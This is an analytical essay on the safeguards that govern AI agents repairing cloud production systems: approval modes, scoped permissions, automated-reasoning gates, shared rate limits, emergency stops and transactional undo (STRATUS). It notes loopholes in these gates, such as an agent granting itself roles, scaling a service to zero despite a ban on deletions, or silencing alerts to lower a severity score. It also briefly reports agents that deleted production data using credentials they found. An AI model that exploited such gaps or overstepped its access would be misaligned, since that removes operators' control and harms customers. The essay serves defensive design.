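Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has three modes. In ReadOnly mode it only investigates, in Review mode it waits for approval before every command that changes something, and in Autonomous mode it runs those commands immediately. The customer decides when to switch. Microsoft recommends starting in Review and moving to Autonomous "when you're confident in the pattern", but doesn't specify how much evidence that requires.

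A new agent has read-only access. To let it make changes, an administrator has to give it a role, and Microsoft advises limiting that role to a single resource at first. It recommends granting access to a whole subscription (the account that contains all of a customer's resources) only for development and testing. Within its role, the agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool supports, except deletions and commands that touch Key Vault, where Azure stores credentials.

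The ban on deletions covers commands named "delete" and "remove". It doesn't cover a command that scales the checkout down to zero replicas, although the effect on customers would be nearly the same. Review mode also requires approval for a command that assigns roles. An operator who uses Autonomous mode should make sure that the agent's own role doesn't permit this command, because an agent that can assign roles can give itself more access.

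### Amazon's Ops Agent

Amazon gives its agent less freedom. AWS Ops Agent, called DevOps Agent until late 2026, couldn't change customers' resources before 25 August 2026. According to AWS's *What's new*, such changes are off by default. Once a customer turns them on, an operator still has to approve each change.

*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) quotes the documentation and tests the feature. The customer first creates a role that limits what the agent can do. Amazon's ready-made role is broad and excludes little except managing identities and credentials. But the agent never works with the full role. When an operator approves an operation, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only that operation and its resources. The credentials permit only what both the role and the second policy allow.

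AWS builds the second policy from its own list of supported operations, so an approval can't authorise anything outside that list. The agent also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and the operator approves. These include deleting resources, changing the agent's own limits, and starting a server or program with a role attached, which could indirectly give the agent wider powers.

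A short list of permitted operations blocks some good repairs along with the bad ones. Takayama broke two test systems on purpose. In one, he deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent planned to add a rule, which would presumably have fixed the problem, but AWS refused because that operation wasn't on the list. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, added the route, and the application recovered.

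According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, an approval can include the identifier of the paused command it applies to. This helps prevent an operator's approval of one command from releasing another, but it doesn't show that the command's target is still in the state the operator saw. Since 2 December 2026, operators have been able to run a longer mitigation plan one stage at a time and stop between stages (AWS's *Document history*).

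Some companies avoid the problem by giving the agent no write access. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* describes a product that proposes steps such as reverting a code change or silencing an alert, but never has direct access to the interfaces that would carry them out. It rates silencing as low-risk because an operator can undo it immediately, but a silenced alert can still hide a real failure from the next person on call.

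### Rules, proofs and second opinions

The gate between an agent and production can use fixed rules, mathematical proof or another model's judgement, and these offer very different guarantees.

A fixed rule, such as "refuse any command that deletes a database", is ordinary code. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced a product that enforces such rules outside the agent's own code. If the rule is correct, the gate blocks every matching command, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The rule guarantees nothing about commands that its author didn't think of.

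Commands that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose a rule lets the agent restart at most 5 of the 20 checkout replicas per command. Two commands in quick succession would both pass, but together they would take 10 replicas offline, and the other 10 can't handle the afternoon traffic.

Automated reasoning can find this loophole in advance. An engineer describes mathematically how each permitted command changes the number of working replicas, then adds the requirement that at least 15 must always be working. A program called a solver either proves that no sequence of permitted commands breaks the requirement, or returns one that does. Here it would return the two restarts. If the engineer adds a condition that all 20 replicas be working before a restart begins, the proof succeeds.

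That proof covers only what the engineer wrote down. If a leaking replica crashes by itself while five others are restarting, only 14 are still running. The model included commands but not crashes, so the solver did not check this case.

AWS brought this technique to agents with Greenlight, which it released as a preview in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination that a team hasn't allowed. A language model drafts further rules from the company's runbooks, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for indirect routes to resources that should be off limits. The team can see which past calls a rule would have blocked before accepting it.

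AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Shawn Bice, a vice president at the company, made the narrower claim that Greenlight can verify all combinations of actions "within a specified model", according to UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, which relays Fortune.

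Bice's version is easier to defend. Greenlight's rules start as ordinary prose, and a language model translates them, so an error can enter before the mathematical checking begins, and the gate will then enforce the wrong rule exactly. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results of a related product, which checks a model's written answers against a policy, depend on how well the customer defines that policy.

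Proofs work best for narrow questions. When Ops Agent reviews a proposed infrastructure change, it uses proofs to check that the change doesn't give an application more permissions than it needs (AWS). A broader question, such as whether a rollback will lose orders, is much harder to put into a form that a solver can answer.

A second language model can at least consider that question and may notice a danger that no rule covers, but it can't guarantee that a fix is safe. In *Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage*, Potluri (2026) tested one AI guardrail against 60 dangerous actions, and it let 18 through. A combination of five checks caught all 60. Its overall accuracy was 94%, presumably because it also blocked some harmless actions. By the rule of three, catching 60 out of 60 is still consistent with missing about one dangerous action in 20.

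The reviewing agent in Liu and Xie's patching experiment did worse and let through 115 patches that failed their tests. A second model is more useful for flagging possible problems than for approving fixes. The engineers who operate Amazon's Kiro service take roughly this approach. For ambiguous cases, they consult models from three providers and gather more evidence when the models disagree.

### Identities and permissions

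An agent that uses an engineer's account can do everything the engineer can. If the Financial Times is right, this made the Cost Explorer deletion possible. Google therefore gives each agent its own identity and grants access only when a task needs it. The audit log then shows whether a person or an agent made a change, and Google can reserve some actions for people.

Amazon announced a similar service, IAM for Agents, in December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that it gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* presents this as an alternative to letting agents use an employee's permissions.

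Microsoft's agent also has its own identity, but when it lacks permission for a command, an administrator can click "Grant permissions" and the agent repeats the command with the administrator's credentials. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the button's wording changes to make this clear, and the result names the person who agreed. Still, the prompt appears when a limit on the agent's access has worked, and a tired administrator will find it much easier to click the button than to ask why the limit exists.

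Least privilege, the principle of giving an agent few permissions, doesn't help if the agent can pick up somebody else's permissions. PocketOS's agent found the token it used in an unrelated file. A gate that blocks unapproved network destinations, as Greenlight does, could have stopped the agent from using that token by keeping its request to the hosting provider inside the sandbox.

### Azure's leap-day outage

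A rate limit restricts how often an agent may act. Without one, an agent that misreads a fault can repeat the wrong fix much faster than a person could. Limiting each agent or machine separately isn't enough, as an outage of Microsoft's cloud on 29 February 2012 shows, although that outage involved conventional automation and no AI agent.

The cloud, then called Windows Azure, ran customers' programs in virtual machines, several to a physical server. According to Microsoft's published account, each new virtual machine began by creating a security certificate valid for one year. The software calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year. On leap day this gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the software failed to create the certificate and stopped.

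The server waited 25 minutes for a response from the virtual machine, then reset it and tried again. After three failures, the automation classed the server's hardware as faulty, took the server out of use and recreated its virtual machines elsewhere. The hardware was fine, although the repair would have been sensible for a broken server. Each recreated virtual machine needed a new certificate and hit the same bug, so the automation took another healthy server out of use 75 minutes later.

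Every server kept to its own limit of three attempts, but reaching that limit spread the fault. The spread finally stopped because the system also counted failures across each cluster of about 1,000 servers. Once enough servers in a cluster were waiting for a person to investigate them, the system switched off automatic healing there. Clusters in the middle of a software update, which were therefore starting many virtual machines, reached this threshold 75 minutes after midnight UTC.

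The cluster-wide count also helps distinguish bad hardware from a shared cause, which a count from one server can't do. Three failures on one server suggest bad hardware. If dozens of servers fail the same way within minutes, they probably share a cause, and moving the work won't fix it. That night the bug was in every cluster, so even a cluster was too small a unit. Less than two hours after the first thresholds tripped, Microsoft's engineers disabled service management in every cluster worldwide, so customers could no longer start or change anything.

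AI agents could easily repeat this mistake, because an operator may run one session per alert. Suppose the leaking checkout triggers ten alerts, and each session is allowed to restart two replicas an hour. Together, the ten sessions could restart all 20 replicas at once without any of them exceeding its limit. The limit has to count all restarts of the checkout, whoever requests them. Google's control system enforces such global limits as well as limits on each agent.

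A shared count needs protection against simultaneous requests. Otherwise, two sessions may both read a count of four restarts and each add a fifth. The Kiro team solved the equivalent problem for support tickets with a conditional write. When ten of its agents notice the same fault, only one can record the escalation, so the responsible team receives one ticket instead of ten.

### Emergency stops

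Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause every action in progress, block new ones, or simultaneously withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval. MarketBeat reports that the airline Delta built an automatic stop that cuts off traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

A stop like this limits repetition but can't prevent a single bad command, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds. Pausing can also leave a repair half done, with traffic already moved away from one site and the extra capacity at the other not yet running, so whoever triggers the pause needs a list of what was in progress.

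The gate can also fail. In the AWS outage of October 2025, many recovery tools depended on the automation that had broken. If agents can act only through one control system, engineers need another way to make repairs when that system is down. Google's principles for its agents require a manual or automated backup (Malesevic and Heiser, *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*).

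### What an approver needs to see

In Microsoft's example of a program whose memory use keeps climbing, an agent in Review mode posts a short message at 3:47 a.m. The agent proposes a restart and lists its evidence, including that a restart helped last time. Two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny", appear below the message.

That is enough to judge whether a restart might help, but not whether it's safe. The message doesn't mention which services call the program, whether other copies can carry the load, or what unsaved work the program holds. A request to roll back the leaking checkout ought to contain more:

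| The approver needs | For the checkout rollback |
|---|---|
| The exact action | The service, the current version and the version to restore |
| Evidence for and against the diagnosis | Memory began to climb after the release; explanations the agent ruled out, and why |
| What else the action changes | Bug fixes and security patches that the rollback would remove |
| The predicted harm | Replicas out of service at one time, and the load on the rest |
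| The way back | Whether the old version can read data written by the new one |
| The cost of waiting | Payments failing per minute, and when replicas will start to crash |
| How fresh the facts are | When the agent last read them, and what would cancel the approval |

Approval of a fix is only as reliable as the test it is based on. On the night of the leap-day outage, Microsoft's engineers prepared a quicker fix for seven clusters that were partway through the software update. They tried it on one server but didn't check whether the virtual machines there could reach the network. The package combined two incompatible components, so the virtual machines couldn't connect. The engineers then sent the fix to all the servers in the seven clusters at once, which disconnected even the virtual machines that had been healthy.

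Someone must also be able to review these decisions later. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) recommends keeping the data the agent saw, the rules in force at the time, the model version, the explanations the agent rejected, the action and the outcome. AWS advises recording the reviewer's identity and reasons as well. Without the reasons, an operator can't tell whether the reviewer thought about the fix before approving it.

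### Fatigue and delay

Many engineers doubt that people review agents' proposals carefully. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that reviewing machine-written code line by line leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. The USENIX slides make the stronger claim that keeping a human in the loop "doesn't work" for this reason. Both claims are plausible, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures.

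The closest available evidence comes from programming. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-scanning tool. If the figures are roughly right, many people skip the check even though they expect mistakes. An operator could measure the problem directly by occasionally inserting a proposal known to be bad and counting how many reviewers approve it. The gate would never execute that proposal. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly.

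Even a careful review takes time, and the benefit depends on how good the agent already is. Take the checkout rollback again, which shortens the outage by 30 minutes if it works and lengthens it by 120 if it does harm. Suppose approval takes 7 minutes: 5 to wake up and respond, and 2 to read. If the agent is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer accepts every good proposal and stops a share *c* of the bad ones, the average saving is

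*p* × (30 − 7) − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) × 120 minutes.

| | Agent right 70% of the time | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | −15.0 min | 15.0 min | 27.0 min |
| Reviewer stops 90% of bad fixes | 12.5 min | 19.5 min | 22.3 min |
| Reviewer stops half | −1.9 min | 14.7 min | 21.3 min |
| Reviewer approves everything | −19.9 min | 8.7 min | 20.1 min |

For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to stop just over half of the bad fixes to justify the delay. A reviewer who approves everything is worse than none, because customers wait 7 minutes and no bad fixes are stopped. If the agent is right 98% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would add more delay than they save. The formula leaves out the benefit of what an engineer does after refusing a bad fix, so it somewhat understates the value of approval. It also measures harm only in minutes, which doesn't account for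 lost orders.

### What the Kiro team still withholds

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Kiro team uses Kiro to investigate faults in its own service. Early one Sunday, an alarm reported that responses from a model were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, which narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read it and replied with a one-sentence decision on what to do.

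The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts by default. It can't resolve a ticket or change its severity, and a person must review any fix it drafts. The ticket restrictions matter even though neither action changes production, because a wrongly closed ticket hides the fault from everybody and severity typically determines who gets woken up.

The team also gives each session its own credentials that expire when the session ends, limits how many sessions can run at once, and sets a separate rule for each kind of action. These controls are much tighter than those reportedly in place during the Cost Explorer incident, after which Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

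The restrictions don't slow the agent much, because 96.9% of its tool calls only read information, leaving about 31 in every thousand for a gate or a person to consider. The proportion would be different for an agent whose main job was repair, but the repair agents that Clark and colleagues tested also read a lot before first trying to change anything.

### How much to delegate

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users of agents think requiring approval defeats the purpose of automation, because agents spend their time waiting for people. Garman adds that having another agent check the work isn't enough either. He said an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps will get through 1,000 steps correctly only about 35% of the time (the exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%). He proposes letting agents work alone within proven rules.

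The arithmetic is right if every error is fatal and none gets corrected, but a gate addresses only some of the errors, because it blocks only actions that break a rule. If an agent misdiagnoses a leak in the checkout and restarts the gift-wrapping service, it breaks no rule, so the gate allows the restart and the checkout keeps leaking.

Junghun Kim, an engineer at the games company Krafton, argues for caution in TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. He says AI can still misjudge an incident, and the risk is too high if it then takes a critical action that is hard to reverse. Krafton's agents help people investigate and don't replace the responder. Krafton's average repair time has nevertheless fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, which Kim credits mainly to better organisation. Evidently, much of the time in an incident is spent on things other than waiting for approval. Delta's agents also work under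 human supervision, even though the airline helped AWS develop Greenlight.

The two sides disagree less about particular actions. AWS's guidance sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report, and those it must ask about. A fixed sorting, like any list of approved commands, doesn't account for the state of the system at the time. Google's approach handles this better because it reassesses each request as it arrives. It also leaves fewer requests for people to review, so they are more likely to read them.

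For the leaking checkout, the agent could restart up to five replicas at a time without asking, provided the gate confirms the load and counts everyone's restarts together. It could also roll back the release without asking if the old version can read the new data and the release didn't fix a security hole. Otherwise, it should ask. If the agent proposes deleting the order database, nobody should be able to approve it. Microsoft and Amazon both leave deletions to a person, who has to carry them out without the agent.

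## Undoing a fix that fails

Microsoft and Amazon don't let their agents perform deletions because a deletion may be permanent. If an agent can reliably reverse a fix, its operator has less to prove before letting the fix run. It may be enough to show that every step is reversible, that a failure will show up quickly, and that users can tolerate the damage until then. Engineers can test much of this before an incident. If the fix can't be undone, somebody has to show that it will probably work, which depends on a fault that nobody fully understands yet. In the checkout example, a quick undo lowered the required chance of success from 93% to 71%.

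The operator then has to be sure of the undo, and changes to a live system are harder to reverse than they look.

### How STRATUS reverses a fix

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system for Kubernetes built around undoing fixes that fail. It has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, fixing it and undoing the fix. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. Ordinary code, not a language model, decides when each agent runs.

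STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score:

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

Here *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service agreements (promises to customers about performance) and *L* is the number of unhealthy nodes (the machines that run the services). The weights *w* can be any positive numbers. A complete outage has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent makes its changes in transactions. The term comes from databases, where it means a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Each transaction has three steps:

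1. The agent records a checkpoint, the state of the system before it changes anything.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, one after another.
3. It works out the severity again. If the system is still up and the score is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them all.

So that it can undo a fix, STRATUS saves each command on a stack, together with the earlier state of whatever the command changes. A stack returns its newest entry first. In one published example, the agent deletes a replica and then patches a service twice. The undo agent reverses the second patch, then the first, then restores the replica. If it reversed the first patch before the second, the service would end up with the first patch still in place.

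Kubernetes suits this method, because the undo agent only has to hand back the old description of the desired state.

The undo agent follows the stack mechanically, which is probably an advantage. Vanlightly argues from the Gemini case that an agent that is wrong about the state of the system may do more damage if it attempts its own repairs. A stack of recorded states doesn't depend on whether the model is right about the system. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo, which would bring back some of the risk.

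### The guarantee and its proof

Chen and colleagues call their guarantee transactional no-regression. It means that whenever no transaction is under way, severity is no higher than it was when STRATUS detected the failure. They prove this by induction, showing that the claim is true at the start and that no single event can make it false.

At the start, severity equals *b*, so the claim is true. Now suppose it is true at some later moment. One of three things happens next:

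- An agent reads something. Nothing changes, so severity is still at most *b*.
- A transaction ends and its changes stay. The rule allows this only if severity is no higher than before the transaction, so it is still at most *b*.
- A transaction ends and the undo agent reverses it. The system returns to its earlier state, where severity was at most *b*.

The claim is therefore still true after that event, and by the same reasoning after every event that follows.

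The paper lists three assumptions. The first is that only one agent can change the system at a time, so nobody else's changes get mixed up with the transaction. The second is that undo is exact, meaning that it returns the system to precisely the recorded state. The inequality relies on this when a transaction is reversed. The third is a limit on the number of commands in a transaction. The inequality doesn't need this limit, but it stops a transaction from going on indefinitely, which matters because the guarantee covers only the moments between transactions.

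That limit is on the number of commands, not on time, so a single slow command can prolong a transaction. Chen and colleagues set it to 20 after trying limits from 3 to 30 and finding that agents solved few extra problems after about 15 steps. They did not base it on how much harm users could tolerate.

The proof also needs an unlisted assumption that only agents change the system. But a leaking checkout service gets worse by itself. Its severity could rise from 12 to 20 while the diagnosis agent is still reading logs, and undoing the agents' changes would not return it to 12.

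Outside changes can also distort the decision to keep a fix. Alerts may clear because evening traffic falls during a useless repair, which will then stay in place, or the undo agent may reverse a good repair because traffic surges. A canary release avoids much of this problem because it compares the old and new versions over the same minutes, whereas STRATUS compares the system before and after the fix.

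### What users live through

The paper works through several typical repairs. In these three, the severity in the middle is higher than at the start:

| Repair | Commands | Severity during the repair | Result | Severity on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty a machine | Block new work, move replicas off, add replicas | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a service | Stop all replicas, patch, start three | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept | 15 → 11 |
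| Install a faulty version | Stop all replicas, patch, start three | 15 → 24 → 30 | Reversed | 15 → 15 |

In the repair that empties a machine, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. The rule keeps the changes because it compares only the starting severity of 12 with the final 9. Chen and colleagues call the peak of 18 hidden, but it is hidden only from the other agents. A database transaction can hide its unfinished changes from other users, but a live shop can't, so its customers are exposed to the higher severity until it falls.

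Whether a temporary rise in severity is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts. If a repair raises severity by 6 points, to 18, for 4 minutes, users suffer an extra 24 severity-minutes. If severity then settles 3 points below its level before the repair, it takes another 8 minutes to offset the extra harm. The repair is well worthwhile if the fault would otherwise have lasted an hour.

The faulty version has no such benefit. If severity is 24 for 2 minutes and 30 for another 3 before the undo takes effect, users suffer 63 extra severity-minutes, and the official record shows no change. STRATUS can retry up to nine times, so an unlucky run could cause this damage repeatedly without breaking its guarantee. To limit the harm, an operator also needs to set a ceiling on severity during a transaction and trigger an immediate undo when the system reaches it.

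### Does undo-and-retry work?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated failures, 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it solved 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems and 50.0% of the ITBench problems, compared with 46.2% and 9.2% for the benchmarks' own agents using the same model. STRATUS did much worse with weaker models, solving 23.1% and 19.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 23.1% and 28.0% with Llama 3.3. The GPT-4o models date from July and August 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models would succeed.

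The more lasting result comes from removing parts of the system. With GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retries helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that failed fixes make the system harder to repair. Undoing failed fixes raised the number of solved problems from 3 to 9. If the 9 include the original 3, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

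Undo made no difference on ITBench. A simple restart can fix eight of the nine problems that STRATUS solved there. A failed restart leaves little to undo, so these problems were a poor test of undo.

The AIOpsLab figure is also the best of several. It comes from running GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes the model's output least random. At four higher temperatures, STRATUS solved between 33.3% and 56.4% of the same problems. There are only 13 problems, so each one accounts for almost 8 percentage points.

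Clark and colleagues, several of whom also built STRATUS, later ran it on their own 90 problems with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ended 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate in their test, and they credit undo-and-retry for this. But they report no run without undo, and Claude Code, which has no undo-and-retry, reached 75.6% with the same model. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS often ran out of time and its rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at about 76%. The disturbances may also have interfered with STRATUS's before-and-after comparison, though nobody has tested that.

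All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that grades systems by their evidence, ranks STRATUS below the operations agents that have a record in production.

### One writer and an exact undo

STRATUS's lock applies only to its own agents, so engineers, release tools and automatic scaling can still change the same system. Suppose the checkout has 20 replicas when the agent starts a transaction, and an engineer then raises the number to 30 for a sale. If the agent's fix fails and the undo restores the recorded 20, the checkout loses the ten extra replicas as the sale begins. The undo therefore also needs a conditional write, which restores the old value only if nothing else has changed it since the agent did.

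When several agents are at work, the result can depend on which one happens to act first. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that never detect each other, one trying to remove a virtual machine for good and the other trying to remove it and build a replacement. If the rebuilding agent removes it first, the other gets an error, keeps retrying and eventually destroys the replacement. If the rebuilding agent acts second, the machine comes back even though the other agent was trying to remove it permanently.

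Putting one lock around the whole cloud would prevent this but would also delay unrelated work. Li and colleagues instead lock only the resources that an operation affects, including shared parent resources such as the network that two subnets belong to. In a trial of six operations on Microsoft's Azure, running them one at a time took 33.0 seconds. Running them in parallel took 18.3 seconds, but Azure rejected one. With the selective locks, all six succeeded in 25.6 seconds. The trial illustrates the idea but is too small to show how well it works in a busy company.

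The assumption that a fix can be undone exactly is even stronger. A Kubernetes description records how many replicas should run and with which settings, but not what each replica held in memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the recorded state may not be enough to undo changes to data inside applications or effects on outside systems. An undo also needs a recorded state to return to, and AWS's automation had lost that state in the October 2025 outage.

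Amazon's DynamoDB team learned that a rollback may not restore the original state and that tests often skip the rollback procedure, according to the team's paper (quoted in Willison, 2022). The team therefore rolls new software back on purpose before a deployment and tests whether it still works.

Data formats are a common reason for the difference. If the new checkout version saves carts in a new format, the old version may be unable to read them after a rollback. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a two-phase remedy, using a switch from XML to JSON as an example. In the Prepare phase, every server is updated to read both formats but keeps writing XML. In the Activate phase, the servers start writing JSON. If that goes wrong, engineers return to the Prepare version, which can read both formats. Developers have to do this before the release, because an agent can't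 add a missing Prepare phase during an outage.

*POLAR* (2026) also objects that STRATUS builds its undo path while it runs, so people can audit the path only afterwards. Someone approving a fix would want to see beforehand how it would be undone.

### What the severity score leaves out

Even if its undo worked perfectly, STRATUS would reverse only changes that worsen its score. Suppose a patch makes the checkout record wrong prices but sets off no alert, breaks no service agreement and leaves every node healthy. The score doesn't change, so STRATUS leaves the patch in place and the checkout keeps recording wrong prices.

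A fix that has no effect also passes STRATUS's formal rule, which requires only that severity not rise. An agent could make ten ineffective changes to the settings and keep them all, leaving the next engineer to work out which ones matter. STRATUS appears to have been stricter than the rule in the experiments, since Chen and colleagues describe it as returning to the original state after each unsuccessful attempt.

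Adding different harms into one score also lets a reduction in one offset an increase in another. Suppose an alert counts for 1 point and a broken service agreement for 3. A fix that clears four alerts but breaks one more agreement lowers the score by 1, so the fix stays in place even though the customers covered by that agreement are worse off. An agent could also lower the score by silencing alerts without fixing the problem, unless something prevents it from doing so.

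Before STRATUS declares a failure over, it checks that the alert has cleared, that the replicas are healthy and that users' requests succeed. Checking only the replicas would have ended the repair too early in one AIOpsLab problem, where a service was running the wrong program file. All the replicas looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agent kept looking, found the wrong file and replaced it, after which none of 120 requests failed.

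These tests would still miss the wrong prices, because a request can succeed and return a wrong answer. To catch that, the shop would need to test the data itself, such as by comparing each day's orders with the payments received. This may take hours, so the shop also has to keep the information needed for an undo long after the transaction ends.

### Effects that nobody can call back

Some effects leave the system altogether, or destroy the only copy of something:

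| Effect of a bad fix | What can be done afterwards | What helps beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | Restore the old value | A record of the old value |
| Deleted file | Nothing, if no copy exists | Moving the file instead of deleting it |
| Unfinished orders lost from memory | Ask customers to order again | Saving each order before a restart |
| Wrong prices in a database | Correct them, or restore an old copy and lose newer orders | A log of every change |
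| Email to customers | Send a correction | Holding the email until the fix has passed its checks |
| Payment | Refund it | Holding the payment in the same way |
| Leaked password | Replace the password | Keeping passwords out of the logs that the agent reads |

A refund or a correction is compensation, which makes up for an effect without erasing it. A customer who gets a refund has still seen the charge. Undo can also have a deadline or be incomplete. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for safer command-line agents, notes that a cloud provider may let a customer undo an action without refunding its cost. It suggests that each operation should return its own undo instructions, including any time limit. If one operation calls several others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole group.

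STRATUS makes some irreversible actions reversible. When the agent asks to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead. The program that used the file can no longer find it, so the agent sees the same effect as a deletion, but the undo agent can move the file back. The 48-hour delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion works on the same principle.

Somebody eventually has to empty the backup volume, which is irreversible, but this can wait until the outage is over and a person has time to look. The protection works only if the agent can't empty the volume itself. If the original problem was a full disk, the file has to go to a different disk, and if the law requires the shop to erase a customer's details, moving them isn't enough.

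Messages and payments need a different method, because the only safe time to stop them is before they are sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's effects by how the software can handle them. It holds back effects that can wait, carries out reversible ones and compensates for them if the task fails, and releases irreversible ones only once the whole transaction is ready to commit. This protects only against actions that somebody has classified correctly, since a payment mislabelled as reversible is sent immediately.

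Holding an effect back also gives the software time to check how the agent arrived at it. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a log containing a secret key while investigating an outage, summarises the log and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may leak the key into the channel. Cordon keeps the message in an outbox, traces which earlier data went into it, and releases it only if the whole chain passes the checks. In tests with 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every forbidden effect in time, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. After a message is sent, Cordon can only record it and help to compensate for it.

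A live shop can't hold everything back while a fix is being tried, because customers keep placing orders. If the operator then restores the database to the checkpoint, those orders are lost. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email system that returns to an earlier state, lets the operator repair the fault, and then replays what users did after that point. It also tracks where the new results differ from what users have already seen, and compensates for the differences. For the checkout, the replay would recover the orders, but it must not charge anybody's card twice.

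Few agents can roll back their changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability it covers, and rollback that also reverses effects outside the agent as rarer still.

### When a rollback removes later repairs

STRATUS reverses its own changes within minutes, but an agent that rolls back a faulty release is often reversing someone else's change from days ago, with other changes made since. If version 50 introduced the checkout's leak and version 54 is now live, returning to version 49 also removes any repairs made in versions 51 to 54. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the intervening pull request problem.

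A rollback is more likely to remove a needed repair when teams release more often. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of containing a repair that the team must keep. With 4 changes since the last good version, the chance that a rollback removes at least one such repair is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If AI tools quadruple the number of changes to 16, the chance is about 56%.

AWS advises operators to compare the current release with the one they would roll back to, including software library versions. A remediation agent could prepare that comparison in seconds. If the agent finds no important differences, rolling back is still the simplest choice.

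One alternative is a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. If the leak comes from a new "save for later" button, the agent can turn off the button and leave the security patch in place. This works only if the developers put the leaking code behind a flag before the release. Turning something off can also do damage, as it did at Cloudflare in December 2025, so even a flag change should go to a few replicas first. Turning off the faulty code also doesn't repair data it has already written.

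The other alternative is to fix forward, which means releasing a new patch that corrects only the fault. The patch may remove the faulty change from the current version, provided no later change depends on it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want AI to write and deploy such patches quickly. But a new patch, unlike an old version, has never run in production, so it needs the tests and the canary that the agent might skip to save time.

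An agent that catches the checkout leak ten minutes after the release should usually roll back. If it catches the leak four versions later, and one of those versions closed a security hole, it should turn off the leaking feature if the feature has a flag. Otherwise, it can restart a few replicas at a time to keep the shop open while a patch goes through its canary.

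## What tests and production records show

Every check described so far delays some repairs and blocks others that would have worked, so an operator needs evidence that a check prevents more harm than it causes. Published results usually measure how often an agent fixes the fault, and most don't provide this evidence.

### What a convincing test would measure

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 fixes, of which 900 would work and 100 would do harm. A safety check sorts them like this:

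| | Check lets it run | Check blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix would work | 720 | 180 |
| Fix would do harm | 20 | 80 |

Of 1,000 fixes, the check lets 740 run, and 2.7% of those do harm, compared with 10% without the check. It blocks 80 harmful fixes and 180 good ones. In the earlier rollback example, a working fix shortened the outage by 30 minutes, an engineer shortened it by 20, and a harmful fix lengthened it by 120. If an engineer takes over each blocked case, blocking a harmful fix saves 140 minutes and blocking a good one wastes 10. The check then saves 11,200 minutes and wastes 1,800. If it takes a minute to run on each fix, it wastes another 1,000, which leaves a net saving of 8,400 minutes.

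With a better agent, the same check can waste more time than it saves. If only 10 of the 1,000 fixes would do harm, the check blocks 8 of those and 198 good ones, saving 1,120 minutes and wasting 2,980. Testing a check with one model therefore doesn't show that it is worth having with the next, at least for harms that can be measured in minutes.

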